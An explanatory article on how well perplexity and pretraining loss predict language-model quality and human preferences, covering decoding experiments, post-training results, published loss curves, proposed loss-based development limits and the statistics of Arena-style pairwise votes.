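Researchers can also compute the perplexity of text that a model has generated, but a low value doesn't reliably indicate quality. Zhang and colleagues tested whether more probable text is better by generating 100 continuations of the same opening with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The continuations were equally long but ranged from very improbable to very probable. Crowd workers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings generally rose with probability up to a point and then fell, and the most probable continuations were very poor. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

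Holtzman and colleagues show what the most probable text looks like. They had a similar version of GPT-2 write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods, which are rules for choosing tokens from a model's probabilities:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.
- Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once and looks for the one with the highest overall probability.
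- Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
- Nucleus sampling also draws at random, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", a total of 90% would keep "all", "the" and "your" and exclude "that".

| Source of text | Perplexity of the text | Passages ending in a repetitive loop |
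|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with a far lower perplexity than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. One beam-search passage repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. This happens because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Pure sampling avoided this repetition but drew too many tokens from the unreliable, low-probability tail of the distribution, so its text was often incoherent. Nucleus sampling came closest to the perplexity of human text.

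Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes words that are hard to predict. They thought larger models were unlikely to solve the problem as long as training rewarded only the prediction of individual words. That is a conjecture, but the table shows how much the decoding method matters, because the same model wrote all the machine text and its loss on human writing was therefore the same throughout.

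Human ratings also depend on the decoding method. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of text from one model under 15 decoding settings. Pure sampling gave the most varied text and the worst ratings, while nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered more than variety. Two models with the same loss could therefore get different ratings if their developers chose different settings.

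These experiments used GPT-2, but researchers using newer models still find that repetitive text gets a lower perplexity. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares two diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In all eight comparisons, the same model's text had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than the other's. An AI judge preferred the other model's text in seven comparisons and rated the two equal in the eighth. The model with the lower perplexity often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict. People didn't rate the texts, so the quality result depends on the AI judge, though anyone can check for repetition.

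Simple writing also gets a low perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives some examples scored by OLMo2-13B, a recent open model. A repetitive text and a correct one with very plain vocabulary and grammar had the two lowest perplexities. A short, well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. These few examples can't establish a general rule, but they show why a low perplexity can be a sign of poor writing.

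### Post-training changes what counts as a good answer

A pretrained model may respond to a question by listing more questions, because web pages often do that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used post-training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on example responses written by a team of about 40 contractors. It then used the contractors' rankings of model outputs to train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and rewarded GPT-3 for responses that the reward model scored highly.

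Loss and human ratings diverged in the first of these stages. After one pass over the example responses, loss began to rise on responses held back from training. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. The researchers trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

Human raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 was much better at predicting web text but hadn't been trained to follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond, so part of its disadvantage was that it hadn't been shown what kind of response people wanted. Contractors who had contributed none of the training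 data had similar preferences.

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse on some benchmarks. The researchers reversed much of the drop in accuracy by also training the model to keep giving high probability to its original pretraining text. Preserving the model's skill at prediction in this way made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, report a similar divergence. They trained a Meta model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. As training continued, the model's responses improved even though its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange got worse. They therefore chose which version of the model to use by reading responses to 50 test prompts rather than by comparing perplexity.

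The evidence from LIMA is weaker than InstructGPT's on this point because ChatGPT graded the responses. Zhou and colleagues also ran a separate study in which people judged LIMA's responses to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That shows the chosen version was good, but people didn't compare it with versions from earlier in training.

### How loss can rise while answers improve

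Overconfidence is one likely explanation. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each. Early in training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on six questions and 0.4 on the other four. Later, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.01 on the other two.

| | Questions right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60% | 0.67 |
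| Later | 80% | 0.93 |

The later model gets more questions right, but its two confident mistakes raise its loss above the earlier model's. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. A developer choosing by perplexity will reject a more confident new model, even if it is more accurate, unless the gain in accuracy is large enough to offset the added confidence.

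Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, observed something similar in pretraining. They trained a one-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss eventually rose on new text and on both the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions. But the loss on wrong options rose faster, so the model got better at telling right options from wrong ones. Accuracy depends only on which option has the lowest loss.

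Ni and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens when a model writes freely, because overconfidence about inessential tokens does little harm to the answer. This could explain the InstructGPT result. Each example response held back from training was only one way to answer its prompt, so a model that strongly favoured another good wording would get a high loss on it. Nobody has shown that this was the cause, though, and Ni and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, not human ratings.

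Newer experiments partly confirm the pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for 50 passes over examples of an agent completing simulated household tasks. Loss on held-out examples was lowest within the first few passes, but the agent's success rate could keep improving long after that. Some versions from late in training suddenly performed much worse, so training longer didn't always help.

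Other results show that developers can't always ignore a rising loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after about two passes through the training data, loss on held-back examples rose while performance on the task being taught stayed level, but general instruction-following often got worse. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a support task, its score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. The model had scored 0.78 before this training, so unlike GPT-3 in 2022, it already had an instruction-following ability that further training could weaken.

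The damage can also appear at a later stage of training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more passes over example responses steadily improved a model's immediate scores while its loss on held-back examples rose. Models with a higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning, and the best model before that stage was usually not the best afterwards. The rising loss was therefore early evidence of a problem that the immediate scores did not show.

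### Many chances to find a good answer

Reinforcement learning needs a model to produce at least some good answers, so that it can reward them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that what matters is whether the model gives each good answer enough probability to find it in a reasonable number of attempts. They call this coverage. With N attempts, they measure the failure of coverage as

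Cov_N = P( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N )

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x in the data and π̂(y|x) is the model's probability for it. A lower value is better. With N = 100, it is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives at most a hundredth of their true probability.

Suppose all the responses in the data are good. Model A gives each of them a twentieth of its proper probability and assigns the rest to rubbish. Model B is perfect on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it gives good responses a millionth of their proper probability. The excess loss below is each model's loss per response minus the lowest possible loss.

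| | Excess loss per response | Success in one attempt | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 nats | 5% | 99% |
| Model B | 1.4 nats | 90% | 90% |

B has the lower loss and would please users more as it stands. But if software can check the answers, A is the better starting point for further training, because rewarding its successes can improve it on nearly every prompt. B almost never produces a good response to a tenth of the prompts, so training has little to reward there. Loss and coverage rank the two models differently because loss is an average, while coverage depends on how many responses the model almost completely misses.

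Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines success when a program generates many answers and keeps the best. In their experiment on a small graph-reasoning task, loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They acknowledge that the link between coverage and reinforcement learning is less certain, and they don't study human ratings.

### When a lower loss does bring better text

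Loss is least reliable for comparing models that were trained in different ways. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models with a billion parameters each, varying the training data and the training task. Some models learned to predict the next token, some to fill in missing passages, and some to do a mixture of both. The researchers then trained all of them further on question answering and commonsense reasoning, and tested whether perplexity had predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

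The model with the lower perplexity did better only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the task. This is worse than chance, so choosing the model with the *higher* perplexity would have been right more often. Choosing by perplexity on missing passages was correct 61% to 70% of the time, so predicting text remained informative when the researchers changed what the model had to predict. Zeng and colleagues also note that lower perplexity generally goes with better results when the difference between models is their size.

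In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that perplexity consistently predicted how effective training would be across more than 1,000 models trained on code, mathematics and general tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a smaller experiment from June 2026, compares eight models of 150 million parameters trained with different ways of altering repeated text. Models with lower loss tended to have higher average accuracy on five benchmarks, but they didn't rank in exactly the same order on both measures. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, too little to separate similar models reliably.

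Those studies measured performance on tasks, but human judgements can also improve as loss falls, as they did across the versions of Meena. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that, for small image patches, models with a better likelihood tended to fool human observers more often. All of those models had the same training objective, and Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation might disappear with a different set of models.

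When a developer keeps the training objective, post-training and decoding method the same, a clearly lower loss is usually a good sign, because whatever improved prediction has probably also removed some errors that readers would notice. Models from different companies rarely match in all three ways, which is a problem for OpenAI's proposal to compare them by perplexity.

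## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a better model?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own loss curve. A lower loss seems to help when other things are equal. But later reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a model with a higher loss can easily be the more capable one. Much less evidence exists about which models people prefer, and most of it concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

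### The published curves

Pachocki reported the loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held back from training. Private code is a sensible choice because a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the web. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models.

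A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40% (the geometric mean, exp(−0.91)). At a loss of 0.80, the probability is 45%. The gain per token is modest, but over a file of 1,000 tokens it makes the actual code e^110 times more probable.

The decline has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

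The second line is fitted to only the few models released since February, and the first averages over an uneven period. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, had almost the same loss. A line starting at GPT-4 would probably be flatter, which would make the later acceleration look even greater.

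Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. He also relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That increase would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate.

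### Why loss might measure something important

Pachocki argues that the many techniques used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He says this is equivalent to training a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a file in less space by assigning short bit sequences to tokens the model rated as likely. The average length of these sequences is the loss converted to bits, so a 1,000-token file takes up about 164 bytes at a loss of 0.91 and 144 bytes at 0.80. To produce the smaller file, a model has to use regularities in the source code that the other model doesn't. Some concern layout and naming, and others concern what the code does. For example, a model that can identify a function's purpose has a better chance of predicting its last line.

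The team that built GPT-4.5 also tracked loss rather than benchmarks, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models. They believed a small improvement in loss could produce a disproportionately large change in what a model can do.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. When a model draws a one-token answer at random from its own probabilities, its chance of being right is exp(−loss on that token). If a task requires k such choices and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is

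P(success) = exp(−k × average loss on those choices)

Suppose a program involves 50 critical choices. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time will write a working program 8% of the time. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, it will succeed 36% of the time, although its loss on those choices has fallen by only 0.03. The average loss on a whole file might hardly move, since most of its tokens are not critical.

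Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes how well loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance, even though it doesn't measure success at any task. This is an expert's impression, not the result of a rating study. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly observes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

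Even so, you can't tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer might be able to forecast that its next model will reach a loss of 0.75 without knowing what that model will be able to do.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

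Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is "an excellent research tool" and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it misses everything a model learns later. He compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, which combines a model's performance on many tests into one number. The index is an automatic measure of ability, so it doesn't show which model people would rather use. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists these values:

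| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They have practically the same loss as GPT-4o, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index and o3 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3.

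Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

But the table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, so they are the fairest pair for judging the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Both pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to raise capability.

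The timing of progress also supports this conclusion. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading companies began focusing on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss didn't start falling faster until almost two years later. Epoch AI's figure covers all companies and Pachocki's covers only OpenAI, so the trends aren't strictly comparable. But it would be hard to attribute the progress of 2024 and 2025 to lower pretraining loss when OpenAI's loss barely changed.

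### How much progress happens at a fixed loss?

Comparing a few chosen models can't show how large the effect of later training usually is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate it from 19 reasoning models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download to measure their loss. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

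Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear equation to the scores of the finished models on Epoch AI's index:

index score = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

If two of these models had the same loss but one came out a year later, the later one would be expected to score 6.9 points higher (the coefficient c, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0). Over roughly the same period, the best score of any open-weight model rose by 13.3 points a year. The yearly improvement at the same loss was 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

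The equation explains 90% of the variation in index scores. Ord had objected that recent models may look better on OpenAI's curve because their developers trained them on more code. To test this, Ivanov measured loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the 52% hardly changed whichever set he used. This suggests that code is suitable test material, though there could still be a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

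Ivanov's estimate uses only 19 models. Leaving some out could shift the result, particularly when he used models from a single company, though 52% stayed within the margin of error each time. Release date also stands in for everything besides loss that improved over time, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and possibly training aimed at the tests that make up the index.

The sample probably also leaves out one of the biggest gains. All 19 were reasoning models, so the regression measures how these models improved once the reasoning technique existed. It doesn't capture a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI introduced the technique and the index rose 15.5 points at the same loss. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models.

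### Comparing companies, and limits based on loss

As part of his proposal for a shared yardstick, Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. How well this would work depends partly on whether different companies' losses are comparable.

At present, a lower pretraining loss doesn't mean a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim pointed out. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore treats the slopes of the two loss curves as comparable, but not their values.

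Even comparing the slopes takes some care. If one company's tokenizer uses 25% more tokens for the same code, the same improvement in prediction will look 20% smaller when measured per token. This is easy to correct, but the companies would also have to agree on what text to use. They are unlikely to exchange their private code, and a public sample might end up in training data.

One of four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, so no model could predict it perfectly. A fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.7, but only a sixth if it were 0.3.

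A company facing a limit on how low its pretraining loss can go could also manipulate the loss to look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

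An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a milder version of the trick could be harder to spot. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is an unusual symbol, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of e^−100. This adds about 0.1 to the average loss, enough to make a model at 0.8 look like one at 0.9. Listing the loss on each token would expose the trick. Other methods could look more innocent. Kaplan warns that companies could shift the loss by how they set up training or format the test. For instance, a model predicts a line of code better after seeing the rest of the file, so a company could raise its loss by testing on short fragments. Larsen and colleagues still consider loss harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete number.

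Even honest measurement wouldn't solve the problem of later training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all fall on the same side of a limit set at 0.90, despite a 22-point range in capability. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, holding loss fixed would cut the index's growth rate by about half at most. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining could move people and computing power to reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this shift and thinks it could make development more dangerous.

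### What people thought of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is a useful case because OpenAI has published both its loss and some human preference data. Its loss of about 0.876 was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. An improvement of that size would take about 15 months at the average pace of 2022 to 2025, but nine weeks at the 2026 pace.

OpenAI asked testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to three classes of query. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of the queries in these classes, which correspond to gaps of 48, 49 and 94 Elo points. So they did notice a difference, but in two of the three classes they preferred GPT-4o's answers to more than four in ten queries.

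The lower loss does not explain the whole preference. OpenAI says it also developed new techniques for training GPT-4.5 on data derived from smaller models, and that these improved its grasp of nuance and made its conversation more natural. Testers could easily notice those qualities, which come from post-training.

GPT-4.5 improved much more clearly on factual questions. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* gives OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, difficult factual questions. GPT-4.5 gave false answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. This fits Raschka's view that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training helps it use that knowledge. It may also explain part of the modest preference margin. Testers who ask for help with an email will benefit little from better recall of obscure facts,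 and those who ask about an obscure fact may not know which answer is right.

The public also liked GPT-4.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that it led the site's rankings in several categories, including coding and mathematics, and tied with xAI's Grok-3 in some. The reasoning model o1 was already on the site, so voters ranked GPT-4.5 at least as high as o1 in those categories, even though o1 scores 5.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss, did better with voters than its capability score would suggest, perhaps because most chatbot prompts don't need long reasoning.

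An informal poll suggested the opposite. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, posted five pairs of answers on X, with one answer in each pair from GPT-4.5 and the other from the original GPT-4. His followers voted without knowing which was which and preferred GPT-4 on four of the five questions, even though GPT-4's loss was about 0.03 higher.

Karpathy was surprised, because he had preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. He thought GPT-4's answers looked fine at first but seemed formulaic on a closer reading, and joked that he might have better taste than the voters. He also acknowledged that he might be imagining the difference, that his examples might be poor, or that the models might be too close to separate with five questions.

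The last of these explanations is quite plausible. Suppose that most voters would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of all possible questions, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's testers chose it over GPT-4o. It would then win at most one of five questions about 11% of the time by chance. Having thousands of voters does little to reduce this chance, because they all judged the same five pairs of answers. The poll is good evidence that many people preferred those four answers by GPT-4, but weak evidence that people prefer GPT-4 in general.

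## Is a plateau in the models, the judges or the test?

When human ratings stay flat while automatic scores improve, the newer models may be no better in any way that people care about. But ratings can also stay flat when the models have improved, because there are too few judgements to detect a small difference, the test leaves no room for a better answer to score higher, or the judges cannot see why an answer is better.

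### How many judgements are enough?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for pairwise comparisons. Leave out ties, and write the preference margin δ as a fraction, so that a 57% preference has a margin of 0.07. The number of judgements required is then

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant assumes a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists and a 90% chance of detecting a real one, both common choices. Over n judgements, a win rate close to 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The observed margin must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as a difference, and the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors higher for nine experiments in ten to pass that threshold. Setting δ equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives the rule.

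| True preference | Margin (δ) | Decisive judgements required |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 57% | 0.07 | about 540 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| 51.4% (10 Elo points) | 0.0144 | about 12,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. With about 140 judgements per pair, as in BlenderBot's preliminary tests, an evaluator can reliably detect only a preference of 64% or more. Lee's rule is stricter than requiring a lead of twice its standard error. For a gap of 20 Elo points, Lee's rule requires about 3,200 votes. About 1,200 would make the expected lead twice its standard error, but roughly half of such experiments would fall short by chance.

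Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. Six of them (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26. This seems inconsistent with the abstract's statement that most comparisons have small margins, but Lee points out that pairs with a clear winner tended to collect more votes, so the sample may understate the problem. Close contests were more common on a site where people compare computer code, with 41% of pairs having margins of 0.10 or less.

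The rule describes the best case, because it assumes independent judgements. The judgements in Karpathy's poll were not independent, because the poll used only five pairs of answers. Lee calculates that if all the judgements share a correlation of just 0.0001, the number needed for a margin of 0.05 rises from 1,051 to 1,174. At 0.001, no number is enough. Correlation was not a problem in Lee's Arena data, where users rarely repeated each other's prompts.

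Lee also suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin, and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50 votes and so needs about 731 votes to confirm the difference. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the test could need as few as 66 votes, or there could be no difference to find. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If a developer would care about a 55% preference, it should collect about 1,050 votes whatever the pilot shows.

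Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal. If a new model wins 52% of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the model could be clearly better or clearly worse than the old one. If it wins 50.5% of 1,050 votes, the interval runs from about 47.5% to 53.5%. This still doesn't prove equality, but the new model's true win rate is probably below 55%.

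### The gaps at the top of Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had 9.2 million votes on 427 text models by 22 November 2026. Those models make 90,951 possible pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 100 votes. That day's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501.

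IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives margins of error of 10 points for Carbon's score and 5 for Argon's. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, but if the errors are independent, that lead is uncertain by about 11 points, so Carbon could be anywhere from 4 points behind to 18 ahead. Carbon's 26-point lead over Opus 4.7 is also uncertain by about 11 points, but is almost certainly real.

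Those scores count ties, but Lee's rule applies to decisive votes. Arena also publishes scores that leave ties out. The table uses a version that appears to date from mid-November, when the same two Google models led.

| Comparison | Gap | Expected win rate | Decisive votes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 50.4% | about 140,000 |
| First and third | 17 | 52.4% | about 4,400 |
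| First and tenth | 36 | 55.2% | about 990 |

The leading model had 3,309 decisive votes across all its opponents. The votes needed to separate two models don't all have to come from direct matches between them, because Arena's Bradley-Terry fit also uses their results against other models. The leader's total is enough to separate first place from tenth, but not first from second.

In Lee's sample, about one pair in six had a margin of 0.10 or less, which corresponds to a gap of 70 Elo points or less. In mid-November 2026, the leading model was within 70 points of all the 48 models below it.

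However, a shortage of votes can't explain all of the flatness at the top. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,503 from 84,109 votes, and its much later Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,502. The margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points, so at best Fable 5.2 would be about 7.5 points ahead and would win 51% of the time. More votes might show a small lead, but they are very unlikely to show a large one. If Fable 5.2 is much better, the near-tie must be due to the test or the voters.

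### When the test leaves no room

Easy prompts limit how high a better model's win rate can go. Suppose two models answer 90% of prompts equally well, so voters choose between them at random on those prompts. Even if the newer model gives the better answer to every remaining prompt, and every voter notices, it will win only 55% of the time, a lead of 35 Elo points. Improving its answers to those harder prompts any further would not raise its win rate.

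Choosing harder prompts can help a great deal when the newer model is better mainly on those prompts. Suppose it wins 80% of votes on the most difficult tenth of prompts and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 53%, which takes about 2,900 votes to detect, but 29 votes are enough if they are all on the difficult prompts. Lee proves that an evaluator can gain by first finding the informative prompts and then collecting the remaining votes on them. When the advantage is spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the votes helps much, and Lee found that most of the Arena data was like this. But that data was described in a 2023 paper and comes from a time when models still differed on ordinary prompts. The best models of 2026 may well differ mainly on difficult ones.

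Lee also compares Arena with MT-Bench, a small set of questions that researchers chose in advance. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied from prompt to prompt about one and a half times as much on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that selected questions produce larger and more detectable margins. The published figures give little support to the claim that the margins are larger, since the median was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena.

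Arena's boards show more clearly that the task matters. In everyday chat, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 25 points, an expected win rate of 54%. On the board where users compare working web pages, Fable 5.2 leads by 53 points, an expected win rate of 58%. The top ten models span 26 points in chat and 77 in web development. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards, and the two top tens contain different models. But a gap within one board indicates how often its users prefer one model to another, and users clearly have stronger preferences among the leading models in web development than in chat.

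Rating scales cause a similar problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge who has given one answer a 5 can't give a better one a higher score. If a model averages 4.8, its successor can score at most 0.2 points higher, however much better it is. If the same judge saw both answers side by side, they could still choose the better one.

A win rate against a fixed old model also cannot exceed 100%. Evaluators often compare each new model with the same baseline, which keeps results comparable over the years. The table shows how the win rate changes if each new version gains exactly 100 Elo points over the previous one.

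| Elo points above the baseline | Win rate against the baseline | Gain from the last 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | |
| 100 | 64.0% | 14.0 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 12.0 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 8.9 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 6.0 |
| 500 | 94.7% | 3.8 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 2.2 |

These results look like a plateau when plotted as win rates against the baseline, but they form a straight line when plotted in Elo points. Counting losses shows a steep improvement even at the end, since a model 600 points above the baseline loses about a fifth as often as one 300 points above it. All three descriptions are correct, but only a comparison between neighbouring versions shows directly whether people still prefer each new version to the last.

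Comparing new versions with the old baseline also takes more votes. An evaluator needs about 134 decisive votes to separate the last two versions in the table if people compare them directly, but about 3,300 (1,650 per version) if people compare each one only with the baseline.

OpenAI's original GPT-4 from 2023 is still on Arena, with about 1,202 points when ties are left out. The leading model, at 1,550, should beat it 88% of the time, and the tenth-place model, at 1,514, should beat it 86% of the time. The two look almost the same against GPT-4, although the leader should win 55% of their direct matches.

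Even the treatment of ties changes the shape of the curve. The leading model is 348 points above GPT-4 with ties left out, but only 238 points above it when Arena counts them, because each tie pulls the two models' results towards an even split. Nearly a quarter of the leading model's votes are ties. Switching between the two versions of the leaderboard halfway through a chart would create a plateau or hide one.

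Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a measure that missed what the best models did well. Until September 2026, one score in Arena's tests of AI agents measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that needed no correction earned no credit. Arena found that the newest models needed fewer corrections than others, and changed the score to cover every conversation turn it could judge.

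The mix of prompts can change too. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into contests between two models. Those conversations had longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena corrected for two biases in the new votes, one of them a preference for the answer on the left. But the prompts still differed from the earlier ones, so a change in a model's lead around that time may partly reflect a change in the test.

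### When judges miss the difference

Judges also limit what a comparison can show. If a new model's answers are always better but judges, like the readers of GPT-3's news articles, recognise this only a share d of the time and otherwise guess, the margin is d/2 and Lee's rule becomes

n ≈ 10.5 / d²

If judges notice the improvement 10% of the time, the win rate is 55% and the evaluator needs about 1,050 votes to detect it. If they notice it 20% of the time, the win rate rises to 60% and 263 votes are enough. Doubling how often judges notice the improvement therefore helps as much as collecting four times as many votes. If they never notice it, the win rate stays at 50%, and collecting more votes won't help.

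Saphra and colleagues point out that evaluation gets harder each time models improve, because the remaining errors are subtler or more complex. Machine translation researchers met this problem before today's chatbots existed. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators on news articles. Microsoft based this claim on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, who rated one sentence at a time.

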